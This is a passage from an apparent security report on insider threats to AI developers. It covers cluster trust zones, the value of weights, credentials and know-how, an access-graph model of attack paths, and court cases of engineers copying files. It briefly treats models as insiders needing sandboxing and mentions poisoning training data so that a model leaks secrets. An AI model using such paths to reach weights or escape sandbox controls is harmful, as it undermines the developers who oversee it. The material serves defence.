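The control plane can only partly check what a job does. OpenAI's 2024 architecture used an admission controller, software that inspects a job description before the job starts, to limit container privileges and network access. This check covers the permissions a job requests, but not how its code later uses them. Google points out that training software still needs powerful operations. A run spread across many machines must send data over the network, and malicious model code could use that ability, together with file access, to steal training data or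 storage credentials. A malicious job might also write to storage that holds training data for future models, so its effects could outlast the run.

Reviewed and unreviewed jobs are in separate trust zones only if they run under different identities with different permissions. If both use the same service account, review protects very little, because an attacker can submit a job that skips it. Requiring review for every notebook command would stop most research, so the practical question is which data unreviewed jobs can reach.

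Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file, though a diagram usually shows the file as data moving from a store to a server. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that abused the loading step of Pickle, a common Python file format. Similar models were still appearing there a year later, despite new safeguards. According to Google, some formats store the model's own code in the file by design, and the training framework interprets that code when it loads the model.

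A weights file may contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so an arrow labelled "weights" on the threat model's diagram may carry a program. Read access to the registry matters for theft, but write access may let an insider run code on the inference servers, which hold complete weights and sometimes a decryption key. The same risk arises when automatic evaluations load unfinished checkpoints, or when a researcher downloads an outside model for comparison. The arrow's label should state whether the receiver will execute the file.

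Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures, safe loading modes and a first test in an isolated environment. Signatures help least against an insider, because they show only that a file came from an approved source and has not changed since. They don't protect against an attacker who works at that source.

### OpenAI's research cluster, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's 2024 description of its research infrastructure is useful for checking this map of trust zones because it covers controls at most of these boundaries. It named unreleased weights as the most important asset and also listed algorithmic secrets. The identity provider assessed the risk of each new login session and looked for unusual logins. Kubernetes roles limited what each workload could do, and a key management service released secrets only to authorised people and workloads.

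OpenAI built a service called AccessManager that sent each staff access request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage containing weights required approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to people who might otherwise have asked for a broad one, and humans could catch a wrong suggestion. In the code and build zone, merging changes into the deployment branch also required several approvals.

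The description omitted serving, which was outside its subject, and the details of detection, which were withheld on purpose. Of the services that the jobs shared, it mentioned only storage and secrets, and not the package mirror.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the main protections for weights, including encryption, logging and approval by several people. Under "Insider threats", it lists sandboxed model execution with restricted outbound traffic alongside employee and contractor screening. This supports treating a model as an insider when mapping its access.

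The technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a larger change in design, with OpenAI now assuming that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. In 2024 OpenAI used gVisor, a container runtime with extra isolation, for some higher-risk tasks. It now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code. Two independent layers restrict network traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster, and technical controls should prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary.

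OpenAI has also changed its view of private network links, which connect directly to cloud services. In 2024 it used them to keep its list of permitted internet destinations short, but in 2026 it named them among the alternative outbound paths it has to limit. A private link keeps traffic off the internet, but the service at the other end may have its own internet connection.

In its post of 18 August 2026 on pacing model development, OpenAI said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges (permissions an identity holds all the time) and improved trust boundaries. It had only started implementing some of the new requirements, and many workloads remained paused until they met the requirements. The architecture published in 2026 therefore includes both controls that were already in place and controls that were still planned.

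### What published frameworks make visible

Google's primer, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), follows a model's development through data, training, infrastructure and applications. It covers tampering well, with examples such as an insider who deliberately mislabels some of the images for an abuse-detection model. It also recommends recording the origin of every dataset, framework and model, so that a company can identify which models a compromised training environment may have affected. But the primer assumes ordinary access control and network security without discussing them, so a team that used it alone would understand data and code in detail but know almost nothing about the control plane.

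MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, from reconnaissance to final impact. It draws on observed attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. ATLAS does not show where a particular company's trust boundaries lie, but once a team has drawn a boundary, it can use ATLAS to list the threats there.

SAFE-AI links ATLAS threats to security controls. Kressel and colleagues divide a system into environment, platform, model and data, and require the organisation to address every risk in at least one of the four. These are layers of a system, and one inference server can contain all of them. "Environment" alone covers infrastructure, network, computing and storage, so it can include both a researcher's job and the checkpoint store that the job reads. SAFE-AI also expects most organisations to acquire their models from others, whereas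 a model developer worries mainly about its own weights.

The controls in SAFE-AI come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST is writing overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. One of the five proposed use cases, security for AI developers, would be the closest official match to the cluster described here. NIST planned to begin issuing public drafts in early fiscal year 2026, one use case at a time. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for a different use case, predictive AI (NIST, 2026).

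NIST's project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists no later draft. Its latest entry, dated 20 October 2026, records a name change under an executive order that now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) compares several frameworks on seven dimensions, including supply chains and multi-agent systems. It rates ATLAS partial on supply chains and gives it no credit for multi-agent systems, while Cisco's own framework receives full marks on all seven. A vendor's assessment of its own product deserves some caution. A more important limitation for insider attacks is that none of the seven dimensions covers identities or permissions, so even a framework with full marks could leave out the credentials that connect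 one zone to another. A developer still has to trace those credentials in its own cluster and choose controls for them from the general catalogue.

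## What each asset is worth to an attacker

A map of trust zones shows which assets an insider could reach. He would choose among them based on what each is worth to him or to whoever is paying him. A credential of a few dozen characters can be worth as much as several terabytes of weights.

### Value in itself and value as access

Attackers want some assets for themselves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, a rival can use research know-how to build a better one, and criminals can sell user data or use it for blackmail. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage also lists product plans, source code and customers' identities among the things an AI company has to protect.

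Other assets are valuable only for the access they give. These include API keys, cloud credentials, administrator roles and signing keys, which are secrets used to mark software or login tokens as genuine. Their value changes whenever their permissions change. A credential that can read only one public dataset is worth almost nothing, but if an administrator lets it read checkpoint storage, it becomes worth about as much as the weights to anyone who can reach that storage.

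Signing keys are valuable because many systems trust them. RAND reports that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys, which Windows computers rely on to block malicious programs. In the SolarWinds breach, which began with compromised network-management software, attackers forged Microsoft cloud login tokens and used them to get into the affected organisations' cloud resources.

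Administrator roles can be hard to spot from a job title. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets certain people bypass normal controls in an emergency or for legal and administrative reasons. Some of them can obtain every relevant encryption key, and they may be legal staff with little technical training.

Encrypted weights are of little use to an attacker without the key that decrypts them, so the key becomes valuable too. RAND points out that side-channel attacks, which infer data from a machine's power use, radio emissions or sound, could leak this key, though many experts think they are too slow to leak a whole set of weights. An attacker with the key needs only an encrypted copy of the weights.

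### Five questions about each asset

An asset's value to an attacker depends mostly on how many copies exist, who needs it daily, how large it is, whether the company can undo a theft, and what else it gives access to. The table below shows what is typical for a company with the components in the inventory above.

| Asset | Copies | Daily users | Size | Can the company undo a theft? | What else it opens |
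|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Often dozens, counting checkpoints, backups and inference servers | Training jobs and inference servers; few people need the whole file | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes | No | The model's architecture; sometimes private training data |
| API keys | One record at the issuer, often several copies in scripts and settings files | Developers, jobs, customers | Under a kilobyte | Future use, yes | Every model or service the account may call |
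| Cloud credentials | Many, some valid only for minutes or hours | Jobs, build systems, administrators | A few kilobytes at most | Future use, yes; files already copied, no | Storage, machines or permissions, up to the whole account |
| Source code and know-how | On laptops, in repositories, documents and chats, and in people's memories | Most researchers and engineers | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines | No | Ways to build better models; the cluster's layout; credentials left in code |
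| Training data | Main store and working copies; the originals are often outside the company | Data engineers, training jobs | Terabytes or more | No | Private or licensed content; part of what a thief needs to reproduce the model |

Weights are harder to steal unnoticed than a key because they are so large. A guard or a network monitor has a chance of noticing terabytes being moved, while anyone can photograph a key or read it aloud. The number of daily users also matters, because anyone whose ordinary work involves the asset has an excuse for opening it.

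Training data is usually the least attractive of the five assets. As RAND notes, developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief could get much of it elsewhere. Private collections and carefully cleaned datasets are exceptions.

User data should be ranked separately from training data, even if the company stores both in the same place. Customers' prompts and documents may exist nowhere else, and once a thief has read them, the company cannot undo the exposure. A thief also needs no GPUs to use them, so user data is a more likely target for an ordinary criminal than weights or know-how.

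### A key to the models and a key to the account

An API key for a model service usually lets its holder send requests to models at the account owner's expense, but not download them. An attacker can use the key to run a paid model for free, try one the company has not released, or train another model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. RAND describes how an attacker might use an employee's credentials to reset the limits on a customer account, which would let him send enough queries for distillation.

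In 2025, a member of xAI's technical staff exposed an API key of this kind by leaving it in a public GitHub repository (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, found that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (given extra training for a particular purpose). Some were unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies.

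GitGuardian's system alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and the repository was gone from GitHub within hours. KrebsOnSecurity does not report when xAI revoked the key. Until it was revoked, anyone who had already copied the key could have continued to use it, even after the repository was removed.

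There was no sign that the key gave access to user or government data, and KrebsOnSecurity cites no evidence that an attacker used it. A GitGuardian executive warned that someone with such access could manipulate the models or plant code in the supply chain. However, the reported access was for querying models, which gives an attacker much less power than changing them would. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells tools for finding exposed secrets. An attacker would more likely have obtained information about unreleased products and perhaps some of the private data used in fine-tuning.

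The exposure was an accident, so it is weak evidence of how a malicious insider would behave, but it does show that one staff member's key could reach dozens of models that had no obvious need to share a key. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that someone who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models. A model developer therefore has to consider its customers' staff as well as its own when it decides what a single key should give access to.

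Exposed keys are common. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. Researchers also found dozens of working administrator keys for Amazon's cloud in public software packages.

Those Amazon keys are far more dangerous than a key for model calls, because a cloud credential that can read storage lets its holder copy whatever is stored there, including weights. In 2023, an access token for Microsoft's Azure cloud gave wider permissions than its owner intended and exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. This included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys for other systems, and more than 30,000 internal messages. A master copy of the largest *K2-Horizon* model is about one twenty-fifth that size.

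A credential that can grant permissions is even more valuable, because its holder can create other credentials and may never need to read anything with the original. Companies often call all three kinds of credential "keys", so an inventory that only counts keys will count a researcher's model-testing account the same as control of the whole cloud account. The inventory should list the actions each credential permits.

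### Why a company can revoke a key but not a copy

A stolen key is useful to an attacker only while some system accepts it. The service checks the key on every request, so the company can make it useless by deleting its record of the key. A short-lived credential expires even if nobody notices the theft.

A thief who copies the weights onto his own machines can run the model without contacting the company, so the company cannot block him, limit his use or see what he asks. He can also make further copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

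Revocation only affects what happens next, and the damage that remains depends on the type of secret.

| Stolen secret | What its holder can do | What revocation leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| API key for model calls | Query the account's models | Answers already received, and any model trained on them |
| Cloud credential that reads storage | Copy stored files | The copied files |
| Cloud credential that grants permissions | Give access to other identities | Copied files, and any new credentials until someone finds them |
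| Signing key | Make software or tokens appear genuine | Anything already signed, until every system stops trusting the key |
| Decryption key | Read encrypted files | Every encrypted copy already taken |

The decryption key in the last row is the main exception to the rule that a company can revoke a key. No server has to approve its use, so changing it protects only files encrypted afterwards. RAND cites the DVD copy-protection system, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked. If a thief already has the encrypted weights, the key to them belongs in the same category as the weights themselves.

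Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Brundage argues that no company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in large language models, which would give a stolen model a short commercial life. But someone who wants a model for cyberattacks or weapons research only needs one that is capable enough and that nobody is monitoring, even if better models are available.

### The argument for weights as the main prize

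RAND's 2024 report calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they combine the results of the data, algorithms, skilled work and enormous computing power that went into training. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of that spending without repeating it.

An attacker who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference to use it. He may be able to work out the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) for a model of that generation. At two bytes per parameter, the largest *K2-Horizon* model would take up about 750 gigabytes, so six GPUs of the kind its developers used could hold it, with a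 little memory left for the calculations.

RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect than the alternatives. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and one of them could leave with it memorized. Weights are much larger, and most people who use them can do so through an interface that doesn't expose the file. Ease of protection is a good reason to start with weights, but it doesn't show that they are worth more to every attacker.

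There is some evidence that specialists still see weights as a main asset. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Confidential computing, which protects weights, code and data while a machine is using them, came fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. None of the top ten was specifically about keeping know-how secret. But the experts ranked projects rather than assets, and it is easier to propose a hardware module than a way to stop people talking. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a security company that could gain business from some of the recommendations.

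### Why know-how is harder to contain

In a July 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that know-how is valuable to an attacker. They define algorithmic insights as techniques and design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. Some apply to training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make it cheaper and more capable when it runs. The definition excludes public knowledge, datasets and model weights.

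The study found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which cuts it to roughly a third each year. A developer that stole a year's worth of general progress could, in principle, get the same result with about a third of the hardware. If that saving applied fully to a $78 million training run, the cost would fall to about $26 million, and the developer could use the same techniques again for its next model.

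One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on, though the method alone would not have given them a working model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this kind of asset is harder to contain than weights because it exists in many forms at once, more people need it for their work, and it can be very small. A training recipe, for example, may be in the code, in a planning document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture modern language models rely on, was among the most valuable ideas in the field, and workshop participants said that someone could have leaked it in a casual conversation at a party.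 Knowing which experiments failed is also useful and may take only a few minutes to explain.

Insights are small, which makes other kinds of attack worthwhile. Besides elicitation and former employees, the study added these attack vectors to RAND's earlier list: watching or listening from outside a building, hiding recording devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. A glimpse of a screen could be enough to steal an idea, though it would be useless for copying terabytes of weights.

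The study sets out five security levels for know-how, one for each class of attacker in RAND's earlier report. Each level includes those below it, and the weights are assumed to have suitable protection too, partly because they can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

- **Level 1** mostly repeats basic security for weights.
- **Level 2** adds role-based access, sharing on a need-to-know basis and a formal process for departing staff.
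- **Level 3**, the first intended to stop insiders, divides know-how into formal compartments, labels sensitive documents and requires an insider threat programme.
- **Level 4** separates compartments with encryption and restricts international travel and remote work.
- **Level 5** confines the work to isolated facilities, allows nobody to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and may include living quarters on site.

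These restrictions show how burdensome it is to protect know-how that people carry in their heads. RAND's level 2 already requires a company to keep every copy of its weights on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think equivalent isolation for know-how may be impossible. They say a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights.

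The claim that know-how is harder to contain is convincing, but it rests on reasoning and expert judgement, since nobody has measured how often insights leak. Only one of the study's 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, while most worked in security. The study also does not estimate the damage from stealing a particular insight, so it cannot show whether know-how or weights should come first.

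### How much computing power the thief has

The two RAND reports rest on different assumptions about the thief. The case for weights assumes someone who can afford to run a large model but would struggle to train one, while the case for know-how assumes someone who already has a training cluster, good data and engineers who can put a new idea into practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the need for these resources, and say that a thief without them could still sell an insight to someone who has them.

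The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows both the value and the limits of know-how. According to public reports, two of its models competed with leading American systems on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for one of them at $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Good algorithms reduced the computing power DeepSeek needed, but a small criminal group with stolen research notes would still have lacked the hardware to do the same.

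The best target depends on the attacker's resources. Someone with no GPUs may prefer a working API key, because the company then supplies and pays for the hardware. A group that can rent a few servers gets more from the weights. A rival developer can already serve its own models, so it may get more from techniques that would improve its next one. A well-resourced state would want both the weights and the techniques, and could use the weights immediately while its researchers worked on the techniques.

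Some writers doubt that stolen weights would be much use to a competitor. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, argues that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else" about how the developer did its research. He also thinks that a thief selling access to a stolen model would usually lose to the developer, which could serve customers more cheaply at scale and release a better model. This is a strong argument against stealing a model to sell access, but it applies much less to a thief who wants to use the model privately, since he doesn't have to compete with anyone.

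Banerjee makes one important exception for models trained on a company's own internal documents, because a thief might recover research secrets by asking the model questions. A commenter on Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* doubted that current models contain such secrets or would give them up, but pointed out that the file format could reveal more than the weights themselves, for example if the file includes the model's code. As developers give internal models more access to company research, stealing weights may become harder to distinguish from stealing know-how.

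### Extra copies of the weights

A company may guard the official copy of its weights carefully and forget about several others, so the weights may not have the single level of protection assumed so far. RAND lists backups, researchers' local copies, checkpoints left over from training, and copies meant to be temporary. The security team may not know these exist.

An extra copy of the weights can change the ranking. Suppose that reading the released weights requires approval from two people, but every researcher on the project can read a storage area that still holds a nearly finished checkpoint. The checkpoint is almost as valuable as the released weights, and an insider can copy it without anyone's help. A credential for that forgotten storage area then deserves the same protection as one for the model registry, even though its label may sound unimportant.

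A copy's value depends partly on how late in training it was saved. On *K2-Horizon*'s usual schedule for lasting checkpoints, the last copy before the end of pre-training would be saved after about 99 per cent of the steps, and a thief would lose very little by taking it instead of the final one. A copy from the first tenth of the run would be much less capable. Both would lack any later training that makes the model more useful, although a thief with enough computing power could do some of that himself.

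RAND's evidence for the danger of extra copies comes from outside AI. Thieves stole a laptop containing personal data on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment separate from its live service. Weights are larger and harder to carry than most of these records, but leaving copies in less secure places is the same mistake, and AI companies constantly create new copies during normal training.

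Different organisations may also hold copies. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Staff and systems at both companies therefore had to protect the same weights, which would be only as hard to steal as they were at the less careful company.

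A company should rank each copy of a model separately, according to what it contains and who can read it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of them. For an attacker inside a developer of open models, API keys, cloud credentials and unreleased checkpoints are therefore better targets than the published model.

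## What an insider reaches first

An insider attacker has to start with what his account can access, even if he most wants the model weights. He first reaches the component that requires the fewest conditions beyond those his access already meets. A condition is anything that must be true before he can take the next step, such as a permission, a credential he can find, a weakness in a machine or a colleague willing to help him.

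This is a better measure than the number of machines between the insider and the target, because a training job may pass through five systems on one permission, while a single locked door can stop someone without a badge.

The order in which an insider reaches things shows what a company has already exposed if she turns against it, before any control has failed. It has little to do with what those things are worth, and it doesn't predict what she would try to steal. A researcher can read her team's design notes as soon as she logs in, but she may need two approvals and an administrator's help to copy the released model, which may be the most valuable thing her employer owns.

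### The access graph

An access graph makes the count explicit. Its nodes are the cluster's components, and its edges are the permissions or weaknesses that let someone get from one component to the next. It differs from a data-flow diagram, whose arrows show data moving. If someone pastes a storage credential into a meeting note, the access graph gains an edge from the note to the storage, even though no data flows between them.

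Each edge has a probability *p*, the chance that an insider who has reached its start can also reach its end. A permission he already holds has *p* = 1. The chance that a whole path works is the product of the values along it:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so only unmet conditions lower the result.

A researcher at an imaginary company studies ways to clean training data. She needs code, documents, the job scheduler and her project's storage area every day, but she has no permission to open checkpoint storage. All the figures below are invented.

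| From | To | What has to be true | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Code repository | Nothing more | 1 |
| Researcher | Internal documents | Nothing more | 1 |
| Researcher | Job scheduler | Nothing more | 1 |
| Researcher | Project storage | Nothing more | 1 |
| Project storage | Shared credential | A colleague left one among the project's files | 0.4 |
| Shared credential | Checkpoint storage | The credential still works and covers that storage | 0.5 |
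| Job scheduler | GPU machine | A job can gain control of the machine it runs on | 0.1 |
| GPU machine | Control plane | The machine has an identity with administrative permissions | 0.3 |
| Control plane | Checkpoint storage | Those permissions extend to that storage | 0.8 |

The insider can reach four components from the start. She must meet one condition to get the shared credential and one to control a GPU machine. She can reach checkpoint storage either through the credential or through a GPU machine and the control plane. The first route has two unmet conditions and a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 chance of working. The second has three and a 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024 chance. The credential route is therefore about eight times as likely to work, and it takes much less technical skill.

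If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.80 × 0.976), or about 22 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from a forgotten credential, and removing that credential would reduce the insider's chance to 2.4 per cent.

Ranking paths by their number of conditions can give a different order from ranking them by the product of the conditions' probabilities. A path with two conditions, each with a probability of 0.1, has a 1 per cent chance of success, while a path with three conditions at 0.9 has about a 73 per cent chance. It is still better to start with the count, because an administrator can check most of it against permission records, whereas the probabilities are usually someone's judgement. The product is useful for breaking ties and for finding long paths that are easier than they look. On a large graph, software can replace each *p* with −log *p*, which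 turns the multiplication into addition, and then use a shortest-path algorithm to find the likeliest path.

The example also shows why an insider may not target what he can reach first. Suppose a buyer would pay ten times as much for a checkpoint as for the project's documents. A 20 per cent chance of getting the checkpoint is then worth twice as much as being certain of getting the documents. An attacker who did not mind getting caught would try for the checkpoint, but a more cautious one might take the documents and stop. If he tried to break into the storage and failed, he could lose his job and his access to everything else.

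### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying is correct if each *p* is the chance of a step given that every earlier step has succeeded. But people usually estimate steps separately, by asking how common each kind of weakness is. Multiplying those estimates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

This assumption often fails because weaknesses have common causes. A team that leaves credentials in shared folders may also forget to limit what those credentials can access. Suppose half of all teams are careless, and an attacker's chances of succeeding at the two steps of the credential route are 0.7 and 0.8. The other half are careful, and the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, as in the table, but the chance of completing both steps across all teams is the average of 0.56 and 0.02, which is 0.29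 rather than the 0.20 found by multiplying the averages.

The error can be larger. If we know only that one condition has a probability of 0.40 and another 0.50, the probability that both hold could be anything from 0 to 0.40. For the three-step route the range is 0 to 0.10, so the product of 0.024 could be too low by a factor of about four. Dependence between steps can also reduce the attacker's chances. If the first step triggers an alert and the security team suspends his account, the probability of every later step falls to about zero.

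Repeated attempts increase the chance of success only if the outcome can change from one attempt to the next, as it might when someone asks five different colleagues for help. If the 0.4 reflects uncertainty about whether anyone left a credential in the folder, searching the folder five times is little better than searching it once.

### The same cluster from two other starting points

A platform administrator starts at the control plane, which the researcher had only a 3 per cent chance of reaching. He first reaches the cluster's settings, the job scheduler and other identities' permissions. Checkpoint storage comes next, because he can start a job that reads it, though he may still lack a second person's approval or a decryption key that someone else controls. He could well reach the weights before the research documents, reversing the usual order of know-how before weights, because he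 belongs to no research project and the documents may be in a separate system with its own permissions.

A support contractor first reaches user data through customer records, support tickets and some service logs. The bribed support agents at Coinbase took customer data. A ticket may contain an API key that a customer pasted into it, which would let the contractor query models at the customer's expense but would bring him no closer to the weights. He would reach the weights last, because he has no account for the code repository, the internal documents or the job scheduler and needs someone else's credential or help to get to where the researcher began. He would then also have to meet all the conditions she faced.

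A company needs a separate ranking for each role, including each kind of AI agent, because a single ranking averaged across all insiders would not be accurate for any of them. An agent that uses a researcher's tokens starts with the same access as the researcher.

### The argument for documents and code before weights

For most technical staff, though, the order is similar. The argument runs as follows:

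1. Insiders start with working access.
2. That access covers documents, code and job identities.
3. Credentials are often close to these.
4. So insiders reach documents, code and credentials before production weights, meaning the released model in the registry and on the inference servers.

Insiders have working access by definition, and so does an outsider who has logged in with a stolen staff account. That alone is of little use to a defender, because working access can be as limited as a badge that opens only the canteen.

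What an insider can access depends on the role and the company. Most researchers and engineers can read code and documents, often far more than their own work requires. According to five unnamed people in a Reuters investigation republished by The Indian Express, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job, because most of the code was in a single repository. Some staff had long worried about this. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no weights. The accounts differ on how much an ordinary engineer could learn, but in both, the engineer would reach code before weights.

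The identities that training jobs run under are a bigger problem for the argument. A job can have permissions that its author lacks, so a researcher who can change its code may be able to reach her own project's checkpoints without meeting any further conditions. The conclusion covers only production weights, so it can be true even if she can already reach a nearly finished checkpoint.

The evidence about credentials comes mainly from public code, such as the exposed secrets on GitHub that RAND cites. Such secrets could be more or less common inside AI companies than in public code, and many would have expired or open nothing important. Finding the useful ones used to take patience. Reuters notes that the density of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now search that much material. An insider is therefore probably more likely to find a useful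 credential than before, even if staff leave no more of them in the code.

Even if the company had removed every credential from its documents and code, an insider would still reach them before production weights. Credentials left in a document can then give the insider access to storage.

### Staff who can already open the weights

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the insider must still meet at least one condition to reach the weights. This premise is false for some of the staff who run training jobs, move finished models to the registry and debug inference servers, because they can already read a complete copy of the model. Which of them can do so depends on how the company arranges this work. For those with access, every component they use is equally close, so counting unmet conditions cannot rank the components. What they take, if anything, depends on its value,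 its size and the risk that someone notices.

This objection is right, and it limits the argument to people and programs without such access. A company can judge how serious that limit is by counting the identities that can read at least one complete copy of the weights. If 40 of a company's 2,000 staff can do so, the argument covers the other 98 per cent.

That percentage is reassuring only if the dishonest insider is a random member of staff. A criminal group or foreign service can choose whom to bribe, and would have good reason to start with the 40. It would still have to find someone willing to help, but the technical route from an ordinary researcher's account would hardly matter. The argument is therefore stronger for an employee who acts alone, or a thief with whatever account he managed to steal, than for a well-funded operation.

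Three legal cases involving staff of AI companies give some idea of how this works in practice. One has led to convictions, while the other two rest largely on allegations.

### Documents: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and developed software for its supercomputing data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied internal documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Model weights were not among the categories of trade secret.

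Ding seems to have needed no new access. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, the lawyer Artie McConnell (2026) describes authorised access through routine credentials, internal systems and approved tools. Every check inside Google could therefore have worked as designed. The failure was at the boundary between Google's internal network and an account that Ding controlled.

Sources differ on how much Ding took. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the first indictment, in 2024, alleged more than 500 files, and that the 2025 indictment replacing it alleged more than 1,000. Prosecutors presented over 2,000 pages at trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. If that is right, more than 99 per cent of the pages he took contained no trade secrets, which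 would fit someone copying whatever he could open rather than selecting the most valuable files.

Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. They had an obvious reason to argue this. The jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, but its verdict does not show that few people had access. If the lawyers were right, the case supports the premise that ordinary working access covers valuable know-how.

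It is harder to say whether he took the documents because they were easy to reach or because he wanted them. He had founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models, and he told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. Designs for a supercomputer were more useful for that plan than a finished model. Either his access or his plan could explain why he took these files, so the case fits the argument but is weak evidence for it.

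On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions on 20 August because the evidence was insufficient to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, above the recommended range of up to six months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US has sanctioned his business network.

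### Source code: Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li's case is the closest test of the objection about authorised access, because he had unusually wide permissions. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, helped develop and train Grok, and had access to components across its entire technology stack. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned, he copied confidential files from his company laptop to storage he controlled. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also says he admitted taking the files, in a handwritten statement and in meetings with his lawyer present.

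The complaint lists weights among xAI's trade secrets but doesn't mention them in its account of what Li copied. Other accounts refer to code, including a report, mentioned by Courthouse News, that one engineer, whose OpenAI job offer was later withdrawn, uploaded xAI's entire source code base to a personal cloud account. So a man who helped train the model, and who may well have been able to read its weights, allegedly took the code. Code is small enough to copy from a laptop, and a rival with its own models could learn more from it than from weights.

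This is limited evidence. xAI filed its complaint just 17 days after finding the copying, while it was still investigating how much Li had taken. A company suing over secrets also has reason to describe them vaguely in a public document. The complaint doesn't establish that Li could read complete weights, and xAI describes his access as broad but also as "restricted and controlled".

The relevant boundary is again the point where company files move to personal storage. xAI lists background checks, security training and encrypted laptops among its precautions, but none of them stops a logged-in employee from copying a file he has permission to read.

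In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence to restrict Li temporarily. On 2 September 2025 she barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. The order did not decide whether he was liable and was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless extended. Li was also under criminal investigation at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and his lawyer raised his right against self-incrimination.

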